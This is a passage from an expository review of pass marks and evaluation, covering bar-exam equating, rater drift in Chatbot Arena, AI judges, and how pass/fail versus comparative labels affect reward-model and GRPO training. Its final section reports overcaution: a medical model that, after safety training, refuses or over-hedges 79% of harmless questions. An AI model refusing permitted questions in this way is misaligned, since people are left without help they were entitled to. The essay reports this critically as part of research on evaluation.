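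They also distrust the data behind the mapping. The people who took the trial version of the new exam had finished months of study and a real exam that summer, and they were paid $1,500 regardless of their scores. If they were tired or had forgotten material, someone who had scored 266 in July would have done worse on the trial than they could have if it had counted, and the matching pass mark would be too low.

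NCBE's own later trial is further evidence of this. In January 2026, 1,512 people who had taken the real exam the previous July sat the new one. Their mean score was 617.5, compared with 625 in the first trial, and the old pass marks now corresponded to lower scores on the new scale. NCBE attributed this to less effort and preparation, and kept its range. The Bar Examiner (2026), NCBE's magazine, states that the trial served to "validate—not re-derive" the range. Keeping it was sensible, since volunteers' low effort is a poor reason to lower a pass mark. But the first group of volunteers had nothing at stake either, so the range may already be a little more lenient than the old one.

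### The first results

According to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026), 2,640 people completed the exam that July. The table uses pass rates for the six states that took part, from NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026). The other four jurisdictions are small island territories and Palau.

| State | Pass mark, July 2025 | Pass mark, July 2026 (old equivalent) | Passed, 2025 | Passed, 2026 |
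|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 266 | 616 (266) | 58% | 63% |
| Idaho | 270 | 616 (266) | 81% | 80% |
| Maryland | 266 | 616 (266) | 63% | 69% |
| Missouri | 260 | 610 (260) | 79% | 77% |
| Oregon | 270 | 615 (265) | 75% | 80% |
| Washington | 266 | 610 (260) | 72% | 74% |

Only Connecticut, Maryland and Missouri chose a pass mark equivalent to the one they had used a year earlier, while the other three chose an easier one. Washington's figure is especially hard to interpret because equipment problems forced the state to abandon the July sitting, as Hill (2026) reports in *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund*. In September, 171 people took a makeup exam, and the state offered other candidates a licence without one.

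Pass rates in the three comparable states looked steady while they fell in most other jurisdictions with comparable data. In the 32 jurisdictions that reported July 2026 results from the old uniform exam and had kept the same pass mark, the pass rate fell in 28, and the average change was a drop of about four percentage points. NCBE (2026) also reports that the mean on the old multiple-choice test fell from 142.4 to 140.7. Missouri did about two points better than the pass-rate trend, Connecticut nine and Maryland ten.

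This is what a slightly lenient mapping would produce. It isn't strong evidence of one, because it comes from only three states and pass rates vary from year to year. A new kind of exam may also suit different people. In Maryland, the pass rate among candidates who had failed before rose from 26% to 40%, perhaps because some of them were better at practical tasks than at the old questions.

For people near the cut score, the choice of state matters more than any of this. In the January trial, the standard error of measurement was about 11.5 points, which is wider than the recommended range. A candidate whose true score is 613 would pass about 60% of the time in Missouri and 40% of the time in Maryland. The states may have good reasons to differ, since one may need lawyers more urgently than another, but their different cut scores can't all mark the same minimum level of competence.

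### What "defensible" can mean

Smith called the range "statistically defensible" when NCBE announced it (NCBE, 2025). Statistics can show how closely the judges agreed, how old scores relate to new ones and how many people will pass, but not that 616 is the right pass mark. Once testers stop claiming to have found a true boundary, a defensible pass mark is a judgement by people with the standing to make it, who record their method so that others can repeat and challenge it.

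The new bar exam meets some of these conditions better than others. Experienced lawyers and judges made the judgements, and the licensing authority in each jurisdiction makes the final choice. Schwartz reports that the panel was split among four rooms and that ratings were consistent across them. This is some evidence that another panel would agree, although all four groups had the same training and the same description of a borderline candidate. The written record is weaker. NCBE has published a good deal about the exam's reliability, but a critic of the range also needs the cut score from each method and the advisory panel's reasons for how it weighed the methods.

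A standard that is open to challenge will sometimes change, which can seem to prove Glass right. FindLaw reports that Washington's supreme court lowered the state's old pass mark by six points to match the new exam, and let people who had taken the exam since 2020 apply again if their scores now qualified. Someone who had failed with 262 could become a lawyer without retaking the exam. The court had learned nothing new about that person's ability, but it gave a public reason for the change and applied the new mark to past candidates as well as future ones.

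Washington's trouble in July could also provide evidence of how people below the pass mark perform at work, which panels almost never get. Some of the candidates who accepted a licence without the exam would presumably have failed it. If researchers followed their work for several years and compared it with that of new lawyers who had passed, they could begin to see whether the pass mark separates people who serve clients well from those who don't.

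## Whether absolute judgements stay stable

Supporters of comparisons expect the people who apply a pass mark to gradually change what they accept, which would make even a defensible mark of little use. Both Thurstone and Stewart and colleagues argued that a judge has to remember a standard to rate a single answer, but not to compare two answers side by side. If the remembered standard changes, "acceptable" may mean something different in last year's training data than it does today. The three views disagree more about whether standards drift than about any other factual question.

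### Harsher votes on unchanged models

The largest test, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* by Chen, Zheng and Zhu, analysed 1,260,967 votes that visitors to Chatbot Arena cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Each visitor wrote a prompt, read answers from two models whose names were hidden until after the vote, and picked a winner, called a tie or voted that "both are bad".

The researchers kept only votes on pairs of models that had not changed. Each model was either a dated version that its developer had published as fixed, such as GPT-4's release of 14 March 2023, or a model with fixed, publicly available weights. Any change in the verdicts on a pair therefore had to come from the voters, their prompts or the way the site ran.

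They describe each vote with a threshold model. A voter thinks the two answers have qualities q_A and q_B, and accepts an answer only if its quality reaches a threshold r:

both are bad if max(q_A, q_B) < r

A voter rejects both answers if both fall below the threshold, and otherwise picks the better one. Suppose a voter scores the two headache answers, A and B, at 4 and 5. With a threshold of 3, the voter picks B. If the threshold rises to 6, the voter rejects both, although B is still one point better. The voter also rejects both if the threshold stays at 3 but, after reading more carefully, the voter lowers the scores to 1 and 2.

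For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise was 1.56 points a month without the final week, when traffic surged and "both are bad" votes jumped. Most pairs were on the site for only a few months, so this trend combines many overlapping pairs. But 14 pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose in all 14, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

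In Rho and Lee's formula for the reject button, a drop of about half a point in every answer's score would produce that increase. An answer that scored 0.3 in the earlier period would pass then but fail in the later period. On average, the later votes came only about five months after the earlier ones.

The order of the models was much more stable. The extra rejections replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ties didn't change. In 2024, the year with 92% of the votes, rejections rose by 1.91 points a month, but the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed at about 66.5%, with a trend of 0.00. Allowing for chance, that share could have moved by up to 1.9 points in either direction over the period, while rejections rose by about 14 points.

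The threshold model doesn't guarantee this result. When the threshold rises, some comparisons no longer produce a winner, and the stronger model may have done best in those comparisons. The order was also less stable in 2023, when the stronger model's share fell to 9.4 points below its May level before partly recovering. Those months had few votes, on a small set of early models, so the strongest evidence that comparisons stay stable covers less than eight months.

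The measured gap between two models also depends on which models they are compared with. Using a larger set of Arena votes from the same period, Bakshi and colleagues found that the larger version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7% of decisive votes, whereas the two models' results against other models implied a rate of 60.3%.

### Other explanations for the rise

A shift towards harder questions from voters probably explains little of the rise. The public data contain no prompts or answers, but they record each prompt's language and length and seven features related to difficulty, such as whether it needs specialist knowledge. One AI model labelled all the prompts against the same criteria, so the labels mean the same thing throughout. Adjusting for these features and for the length of the conversation hardly reduced the rise.

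| Votes included | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| The same votes, adjusted for prompt and conversation | 1.57 |
| Easy English prompts with a single question | 1.30 |
| Pairs of dated OpenAI or Anthropic models | 1.41 |
| Pairs of models with stable answer lengths | 1.16 |
| All votes, compared only between changes to the voting page | 1.03 |

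This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the recorded features explain only about 2% of the variation in votes. Chen and colleagues calculate that if hidden features were as closely linked to the rise as the recorded ones, the two together would have to explain about 23% of the variation to account for the whole rise. That is about 12 times as much as the recorded features explain alone.

A company can also run an unchanged model with different hidden instructions or a lower limit on length. Such changes would usually affect how much the model writes, so the researchers looked separately at eight models whose answers had stayed about the same length. The site's developers also changed the code for the voting page 56 times, but rejections still rose between changes.

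The researchers ran the analysis in 28 ways. Rejections rose in every one, and the rise was statistically significant in all but one. The exception used prompts that many visitors had entered, which comes closest to keeping the questions the same. Its estimate of 1.61 points a month was close to the main one but was based on too few votes to be precise.

### Regular voters and newcomers

Ratings of an unchanged product often fall because the first buyers are enthusiasts and later ones are not. To see whether this explained the trend, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters who used the site over at least a month. The same voter's rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though this estimate comes from only 11,642 votes. (The site identified voters by network address, so a "voter"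 may sometimes be a household or an office.)

Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. With each passing month, a newcomer's first recorded vote on a given pair was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad", probably because newcomers had become used to better chatbots elsewhere.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* explains this with an old idea in psychology, that people judge a thing against all the similar things they have experienced. As chatbots improve, the reference point rises and an unchanged chatbot seems worse. Votes across the whole site fit this explanation. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, yet visitors rejected both answers in 19.4% of votes at the start of the period and 20.6% at the end. But average model quality was almost perfectly correlated with time, so the researchers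 can't separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over the same months.

The results give less support to Stewart and colleagues' theory that people compare each item with the one just before it. Voters who had just seen a strong model were no harsher on the next pair. This is only a rough test, because a strong model can still answer a particular prompt poorly.

### Correcting the drift with frozen models

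Voters became harsher on nearly all the models, so the researchers could use some models to correct the results for others. For each of 18 unchanged models with at least 10,000 votes, they estimated how much rejections had shifted each month on pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted that shift from the model's results.

Suppose voters reject a model's pairs 15% of the time in January and 22% in May, while rejections on all the other unchanged pairs rise by 6 points. The correction attributes 6 of the 7 points to the voters and leaves 1 point unexplained. Without the correction, rejection rates rose by an average of 1.40 points a month across the 18 models, and 17 of them appeared to be getting significantly worse. With it, the average rise fell to 0.19 points a month. Rejection rates still rose significantly for three models and fell significantly for one.

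The unchanged models worked much like anchor questions in equating, but they revealed a change in the judges rather than in the test or the candidates. They were imperfect anchors because they kept receiving new prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest saving some prompts and answers and having people judge them again in each period. The doctors' barely acceptable reply to the headache message could be used this way. A drop in how often judges accept it, from 90% in January to 75% in June, would show that the judges had changed.

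The correction works on averages, so it helps developers track how often people accept a model's answers. It is less useful for cleaning up training data, because a developer who knows that rejections have risen by 6 points still can't tell which of this month's rejected answers the same judges would have accepted in January.

The correction also restores an earlier standard, which may not have been a good one. Chen and colleagues say that if users' needs have really grown, a measure of current satisfaction should reflect that, and they recommend reporting both the corrected and uncorrected figures. Allowing for changed needs makes sense for a tool that drafts emails. But a patient with a bleed on the brain needed the same advice in 2023 and 2024, so if voters changed their minds about whether an answer was acceptable, they were wrong at least once.

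### Raters with a written standard

Arena's voters had no definition of "bad" and no examples of acceptable answers. The study is therefore strong evidence that untrained people without written criteria use a reject button differently over time, but much weaker evidence about trained judges who have such criteria. It also can't show whether voters adopted a stricter standard or read more closely, which call for different remedies. Written criteria can keep the standard stable, but a judge who reads more carefully will still find faults that an earlier judge missed.

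Essay markers in large exams usually have a written standard with examples. According to the scoring instructions in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), a committee picks real student essays to illustrate different scores, and markers rely heavily on these essays.

Individual raters' scoring drifts over time. Lamprianou, Tsagari and Kyriakou (2020), in *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination*, studied the markers of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Neither the markers' severity nor their consistency was stable, so their marking in one year was a poor guide to the next. Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2015), in *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, found that trained classroom observers' scoring changed most in their first days and kept drifting for nearly two years.

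The overall effect can still be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that maths marking stayed fairly stable from one round of testing to the next, while marking of short English answers became slightly harsher. Essay markers became harsher on some traits and more lenient on others. Overall, drift moved students' results by less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide. The company's business is scoring tests, so it has an interest in this result, but the finding is compatible with the other two. When some raters become stricter and others more lenient, much of the change cancels out in the average, though this doesn't help a student whose essay has only one marker. On Arena, the shift had a common direction, so averaging more votes wouldn't have removed it.

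The closest evidence on AI comes from *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), which analysed 2,611 recordings of an AI system that conducts job interviews. Reviewers scored the recordings with a nine-part rubric. The two main reviewers both scored the same nine batches between May and August 2026, and one was stricter than the other in every batch, by about 0.8 standard deviations overall. The gap varied somewhat but showed no trend.

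The two reviewers disagreed mostly about matters of degree. The second reviewer scored 1.40 standard deviations lower on delays, which required deciding how long a pause is too long, but the two agreed closely on whether the video had frozen. This suggests that a standard stays more stable when it depends on whether something happened, as does a criterion such as "tells the patient to call 999".

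When the stricter reviewer joined, the raw scores stopped showing any improvement. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for who had scored what, the AI interviewer's scores were rising by about 0.10 standard deviations a month. They could make this adjustment only because the reviewers had worked on the same batches. If both reviewers had become stricter at the same rate, the scores would have made the interviewer seem to be getting worse. Arena's voters showed this kind of drift, and reviewers would have to score some old recordings again to detect it.

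None of these studies repeats the Arena test with trained judges who apply written criteria to unchanged AI answers for a year or more. They give reason to expect less drift in the average, especially when the criteria concern plain facts, but they don't show that the drift disappears.

### When the judge is an AI model

A developer can keep an AI judge unchanged over time, which is impossible with a person. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026) uses a frozen AI rater to study how the reviewers of a machine-learning conference have changed. Both the reviewers and the AI rater scored the same papers from eight successive years. A change in the papers should affect both sets of scores, so a shift in only the human scores suggests that the reviewers changed.

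Many developers use a judge that another company hosts and updates. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI models score 2,377 school essays and compared older models with their successors in five cases. The scores shifted in all five. In the largest shift, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, with the same essays and rubric. On a second set of essays, pairs of trained human raters differed by only about 1% of the scale on average.

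Anchors also help here. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new models was enough to detect four of the five shifts reliably. Correcting the scores with a sample of 100 human-scored essays removed almost all of the 133-point drop. But the same kind of correction fixed only the average severity of one of the strictest judges, not its disagreements with people about particular essays. That judge still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of a 600-point pass mark, down from 57%. The human scores used for this check came from practice essays and contain errors of their own.

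### Three ways AI judges go wrong

An AI judge can also be unreliable within a single day, though the evidence on this seems at first to conflict. Two studies favour absolute scores, or at least cast doubt on comparisons, while a third finds that absolute scores fail at a task where comparisons work well.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how much an answer's style affects AI judges. They recorded which of two answers each of four judges preferred, then told another model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more confident, more elaborate or more agreeable without changing any facts. The rewrite reversed about 35% of verdicts when the judges compared the two answers directly, and about 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

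Some of this robustness may come from coarse scoring, since a judge that gives most answers the same score has few verdicts to reverse. A further test suggests that this is not the whole explanation. The researchers used prompts with formatting rules that a program could check, and made rule-breaking answers sound more confident. Comparisons became much less accurate, especially when an answer had broken only one or two of three rules, but scoring each answer separately identified the better one about as often as before.

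*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) asked two OpenAI models to judge each pair of answers 50 times. The pairs were chosen to be similar in quality, and the two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The judges still usually picked a winner, but on average 13.6% of their verdicts disagreed with the majority. A developer would need 11 repeats on average to match the majority of all 50 verdicts 95% of the time. A setting that made the judges more predictable reduced the disagreement but didn't eliminate it.

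Separate scores were noisy as well. According to Yagubyan, a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. With that much noise, and assuming scores follow a bell curve, an answer that averages 9.3 would miss a pass mark of 9 about 31% of the time. Repeating the judgement reduces this noise, but as Sunkavalli points out, it doesn't correct a judge that is consistently too harsh.

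The third study, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), looks at best-of-N selection. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores, which many developers would consider good enough. But choosing the highest-scoring answer to each prompt captured only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

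The overall correlation was misleading because every model answers some prompts better than others, and the judge's scores reflected that. About three-quarters of the variation in its scores was between prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge used about 20 different scores in practice, and two answers to the same prompt got the same score 67% of the time. If four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, the system chooses at random, and its choice is worth 0.74 on average.

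When the same judge compared 7,000 pairs of answers directly, ties fell from about 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement it captured rose from 21% to 61%. But in a test with four candidates and a fixed computing budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer.

These results are consistent because a comparison magnifies any difference between two answers. If the difference is real but small, as it often was in Landesberg's data, the judge can find it. If the answers differ only in tone, the judge may mistake tone for quality, and if they hardly differ at all, the verdict may be close to chance. A coarse score hides all three kinds of difference. When Tripathi and colleagues gave judges answers that followed the rules equally well, the judges correctly gave them equal scores 85–93% of the time but called a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons, even though the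 instructions allowed ties. In Landesberg's data, the reference scores tied only 16% of the time, so most of the judge's ties concealed a difference.

Ordinary comparisons also can't reveal the variation between prompts, because it corresponds to c(x), the constant that cancels out of the Bradley–Terry model. This variation doesn't help a system choose among four answers to the headache message, but it could help show that all four are bad. Scores that are poor for best-of-N selection might therefore still be useful for deciding whether to send any answer, although Landesberg didn't test this use.

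The exact figures probably won't carry over to current models. The judges in Tripathi and colleagues' study were open-weight models from 2024, and Yagubyan used two small models from one company. In a smaller test by Landesberg, scoring answers separately captured between 19% (with Llama 3.3) and 69% (with GPT-5.2) of the possible improvement, so a better judge can remove much of the weakness in choosing among answers. Before relying on a judge, a developer can measure both weaknesses by checking whether it rates bad answers higher when they are rewritten in a more confident tone, and how often it picks the best of several answers to one prompt.

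## Whether the kind of label changes the trained model

Two answers that differ in quality can get the same coarse score, and a forced comparison can make a trivial difference look large. To find out whether these errors affect training, researchers need both kinds of label on the same answers. Otherwise, a difference between the trained models could come from the prompts or the annotators instead of the kind of label.

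Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), at the chip company Nvidia, made what they describe as the first such comparison in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators saw a prompt with two answers and rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better answer, with no option to call a tie, and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better.

At first the annotators agreed only moderately about the comparisons, with a score of 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed widely, which raised agreement to 0.843. Dropping the 22% of pairs with no clear winner raised it to 0.878, compared with 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings. The last step was bound to raise agreement because it removed pairs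 that people disagreed about, so the higher score is weaker evidence for comparisons than it seems.

The comparisons showed differences that the ratings missed. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one answer. *RRC* (2026) describes a similar problem in a reward model that labels one answer at a time. The model's scores clustered near certainty and barely separated answers of similar quality.

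Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model should score a better answer above a worse one.

| Labels used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

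The difference between 93.0% and 92.7% is well within the margin of error for a test of this size. Ignoring the strength of preferences lowered the score more than switching from ratings to comparisons did. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little if training uses all the information in them. Other research is mixed. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) reports that training on pairs improved maths reasoning and the ranking of speech recordings, but neither method was consistently better on Atari games.

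The models are similarly accurate, but their scores can't be used in the same way. The model trained on ratings gives scores mostly between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every answer that scores below 3. The best model trained with comparisons gives scores from −33.5 to 2.65, which are meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

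The test also provides little evidence about sets of answers that all fail, because the researchers excluded the "Neither response is valid" labels. The ratings may not have been fully absolute, because annotators could see both answers while rating each one.

### The gap between two answers

If training on comparisons uses only the difference between two answers, pairs with a large difference should improve the model most. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by AI models. Itَ divided the pairs into three groups by the gap between their scores, then used direct preference optimisation to train the same 8-billion-parameter model separately on 5,000 pairs from each group. Models trained on pairs with larger gaps won more often on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers.

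When the gap between two answers is small, they are so alike that training the model to make the rejected answer less likely can also make the preferred one less likely. Pang and colleagues therefore used comparisons only for pairs with a clear gap. For the rest, they trained the model to imitate the preferred answer, and results improved.

When a model is trained to imitate the preferred answer, that answer's absolute quality matters again. The rule for choosing pairs depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it would treat a pair scored 2.2 and 2.0 the same as one scored 4.9 and 4.7. If both answers told the headache patient to stay at home, the model would learn to copy the slightly better one. A developer could prevent this by training the model to imitate only answers above a minimum score.

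RewardBench and AlpacaEval 2 both count wins, so neither shows how many of a model's answers are acceptable. Pang and colleagues also report an average score out of 10 on another test, but an average can rise while the worst answers stay the same.

### How group-relative training loses the pass mark

The training algorithm may turn a developer's absolute labels into comparisons. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does this because it learns only from how each answer's score compares with the average for its group, typically 4 to 16 answers to the same prompt. Training makes answers that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely, with a limit on how far each update can go.

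Suppose four answers to the headache message score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and an acceptable answer needs 0.8. The average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.071, so the best answer has an advantage of 0.1 ÷ 0.071, or +1.41. Training makes that answer more likely, although it scores far below 0.8. If every score were 0.65 higher, three of the four answers would be acceptable, but the advantages would not change.

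With pass/fail labels, all four answers score 0, so every advantage is zero and training uses none of the four correct labels the developer paid for.

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, found that a real training run reinforced some failing answers. They trained a model to judge which of two solutions to a problem was correct. In one case, the model rated a wrong program above a correct one and received a reward of −1. The group's average reward was −1.125, so the wrong verdict had an advantage of +0.125. In a typical batch from early in training, 18% of the model's outputs were failures with a positive advantage.

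### Keeping the pass mark in training

Garg and colleagues' remedy is to measure each score against the pass mark whenever the group's average is below it:

baseline = the higher of the pass mark and the group average

For the four headache answers, the baseline becomes 0.8 and the advantages are −0.7, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.5. Training makes all four less likely, the worst one most of all. Once the average rises above 0.8, the advantages again depend on how the answers compare with one another.

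Training with a pass mark made the models slightly worse on the subject they had practised. Models trained on coding problems scored 65.5% on coding, compared with 67.1% for ordinary GRPO, but 61.7% on maths, compared with 60.2%. Models trained on maths did 1.5 points worse on maths and about equally well on coding. The differences are small, so the experiment mainly shows that a pass mark can be part of training without lowering accuracy much. Garg and colleagues leave open how to choose the mark when the scores are unreliable.

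*NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass/fail labels. When every answer in a group fails, it adds an imaginary answer with the highest possible reward before calculating the average and standard deviation. With four failures and one imaginary pass, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each failure has an advantage of −0.5. This trains the model to avoid all four answers without teaching it what to write instead.

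A simpler method gives every wrong answer a fixed penalty of −1 and every correct one a reward of 0.1. Nan and colleagues found that this could make training collapse. Their own method was more stable and did somewhat better than GRPO on AIME 2025, a hard maths contest. With one attempt per problem, the model solved 10.9% of the problems, compared with 10.0% for GRPO. With 256 attempts, it solved 60%, compared with 53%, a difference of only two of the contest's 30 problems. Their method also limited updates from wrong answers more strictly than updates from correct ones, which may explain part of the improvement.

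In January 2026, Niu, He and colleagues argued in *From Absolute to Relative* for replacing scores with ranks. They had found that as training went on, fewer than 40% of groups of answers contained both correct and incorrect ones, so most of the computing was wasted. Their method, RLRR, uses a model that reads several answers together and ranks them, which gives every group a training signal.

For tasks with answers that a program can check, one version of RLRR adds a small bonus for rank to the correctness label:

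reward = correctness (0 or 1) + 0.1 × tanh(number of ranks ÷ rank − 1)

The function tanh never exceeds 1, so the bonus is always less than 0.1 and a wrong answer can't earn more than a correct one. The researchers also cap the advantage of any wrong answer at 0.001. In a group of four failures, training therefore makes the two lowest-ranked answers less likely and barely affects the other two.

The table shows what each method does with the four headache answers. The signs matter more than the sizes, because the methods don't all divide by the standard deviation. The row for ranks puts one of the two tied answers ahead of the other.

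| Method | Score 0.1 | Score 0.2 | Score 0.2 | Score 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with scores | −1.41 | 0 | 0 | +1.41 |
| GRPO with pass/fail labels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imaginary top answer, pass/fail labels | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Imaginary top answer, scores | −0.80 | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.18 |
| Baseline no lower than the pass mark | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.50 |
| Correctness plus ranks, with the cap | −1.35 | −0.51 | +0.001 | +0.001 |

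When answers are scored, the imaginary top answer doesn't always prevent a failing answer from being rewarded. If the best real answer scored 0.7 instead of 0.3, it would still miss the pass mark but have a positive advantage. A baseline at or above the pass mark prevents this.

Despite the paper's title, RLRR did best overall when it kept the correctness label. These are average percentages of problems solved by a small model and a larger one:

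| Reward | Maths, small | Logic, small | Maths, larger | Logic, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (GRPO) | 53.4 | 12.5 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Ranks only | 55.5 | 18.8 | 64.1 | 61.9 |
| Correctness plus ranks | 55.4 | 24.8 | 65.9 | 64.8 |

A further test suggests that the ranks themselves account for only part of the improvement. Niu and colleagues ranked correct answers above wrong ones but otherwise ordered the answers at random. Average accuracy on four sets of maths problems was 36.3% with GRPO, 37.5% with this partly random ranking and 38.0% with the ranking model. About 70% of the improvement therefore didn't depend on knowing which failure was less bad. That part may have come from having some signal in every group, or from the cap, which stops training from rewarding failures.

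Ranks were more useful for writing tasks, which have no correctness label. Converting scores into ranks raised average results on a writing test from 72.9 to 73.6 out of 100 with one existing reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with another. The researchers' own ranking model reached 81.3. Ranking may help here because one extreme score can distort a group's average, whereas ranks stay within a fixed range.

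They also tried replacing the group average with a fixed baseline for correctness throughout training. Accuracy fell significantly and training became unstable. This seems to conflict with Garg and colleagues' results, but their baseline stays fixed only while a group is below the pass mark. By the end of training, their method measured about 80% of outputs against the group average. A pass mark seems to work better as a minimum for the baseline than as a permanent replacement for the average.

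### Is it a mistake to reward the least bad answer?

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard argument that if an answer's reward depends only on that answer, subtracting the group average makes training less noisy but doesn't change its expected direction. An answer that scores 0.3 becomes more likely when most alternatives score less, and less likely once most of them score more, so on this view rewarding it is a step toward better answers.

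Dividing by the standard deviation weakens this argument. Suppose the model tells the headache patient to lie down in 47.5% of its answers (score 0.1), to see a family doctor next week in 47.5% (score 0.3), and to call 999 in 5% (score 0.9). If training only subtracts the average score, it reinforces each "call 999" answer about ten times as strongly, on average, as each "family doctor" answer. With groups of four and division by the standard deviation, that ratio falls to about 2.5. "Call 999" still becomes more common, but more slowly, because most groups contain no such answer, and in those groups the division magnifies the small difference between the two bad answers.

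*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a worst case from training a recommendation system, in which a suggestion that matched the choice of one person out of 40 could get the same advantage as one that matched all 40. Some versions of GRPO avoid this by not dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Pass/fail rewards are much less affected, because the gap between a pass and a failure is always the same size.

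A reward based purely on rank, by contrast, depends on the other answers in the group. Gao and colleagues show that GRPO then trains the model through a zero-sum competition among those answers. The model can still improve because better answers tend to win, but if the reward is an answer's share of wins, the group's average reward stays at one half throughout training.

The kind of label matters most on hard prompts. If only 5% of the model's answers tell the patient to call 999, 81% of groups of four contain no such answer, and ordinary GRPO with pass/fail labels learns nothing from those groups. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that correct answers in the remaining groups get too little credit. At least one answer in each of these groups passes, so the group average is at least 0.25, even though the true pass rate is 0.05. A correct answer's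 advantage, before any division by the group's standard deviation, is therefore at most 0.75 instead of 0.95.

Yang and colleagues point out that the estimate is unbiased when averaged over all groups, including those with no signal, so it is less clear that hard prompts are disadvantaged overall. They still got better results in maths when they corrected the weights for each prompt's difficulty.

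Garg and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence that rewarding failures can speed up learning. Halfway through training on coding, ordinary GRPO found a correct verdict within 16 attempts on 87.0% of the hard problems, compared with 75.6% when failures could never be rewarded. By the end, the lead had almost disappeared (81.7% compared with 80.9%), partly because ordinary GRPO had got worse.

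I think the answer depends on whether a failing response with a higher score is closer to passing. A proof with one wrong step usually is, because the model can keep the rest and fix that step. In an emergency, advice to see a family doctor next week may not be, because it gives the patient a reason not to call 999. If that advice scores higher because of a clearer layout, rewarding it teaches the model nothing about emergencies. Developers can test this by checking whether prompts where the scores of failing responses rise early in training produce more passes later.

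The argument about steps also assumes that training continues until good answers appear. If the model never produces one, it learns to give the best of its failing answers, and users receive that answer when the developer releases the model. A baseline no lower than the pass mark therefore seems better for a safety rule, even if the model learns more slowly at first. There is less reason to avoid rewarding partial progress on an essay or a maths problem.

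### Counting unacceptable answers

None of these experiments measured how often a trained model gives dangerous advice. Elhassan and colleagues warn that training on clinical preferences could make answers more persuasive without making them more reliable. A proper test would train otherwise identical models on different kinds of label and compare how often they broke a fixed rule. Safe RLHF did measure harmful answers, but its main method trained on comparisons and safety labels together. The film-review experiment with a reject button counted false acceptances, but only when choosing among answers from an already trained model.

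*Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (Nghiem, Panda and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether the kind of label matters. The researchers used medical prompts at four levels of harm, from harmless questions to requests for help with serious wrongdoing. A judge labelled each answer as accepting the request, responding with caution or refusing. The researchers first trained models on pass/fail labels with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, then built preference pairs from the same verdicts and continued training with direct preference optimisation.

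After one round in which each model judged its own training answers, the safety scores of three general-purpose models rose by 0.04 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score of Meditron, a model with extra medical training, rose from 0.57 to 0.81. But Meditron also refused 79% of harmless questions or answered them with unnecessary caution, up from 17%.

The safety score makes this look better than it was. About three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, so a model that refused everything would score about 0.75. Meditron scored only slightly higher, and the other three models scored lower even after training. A release standard based on this score could favour a medical assistant that never answers a question, so Nghiem and colleagues are right to report wrongful refusals separately.

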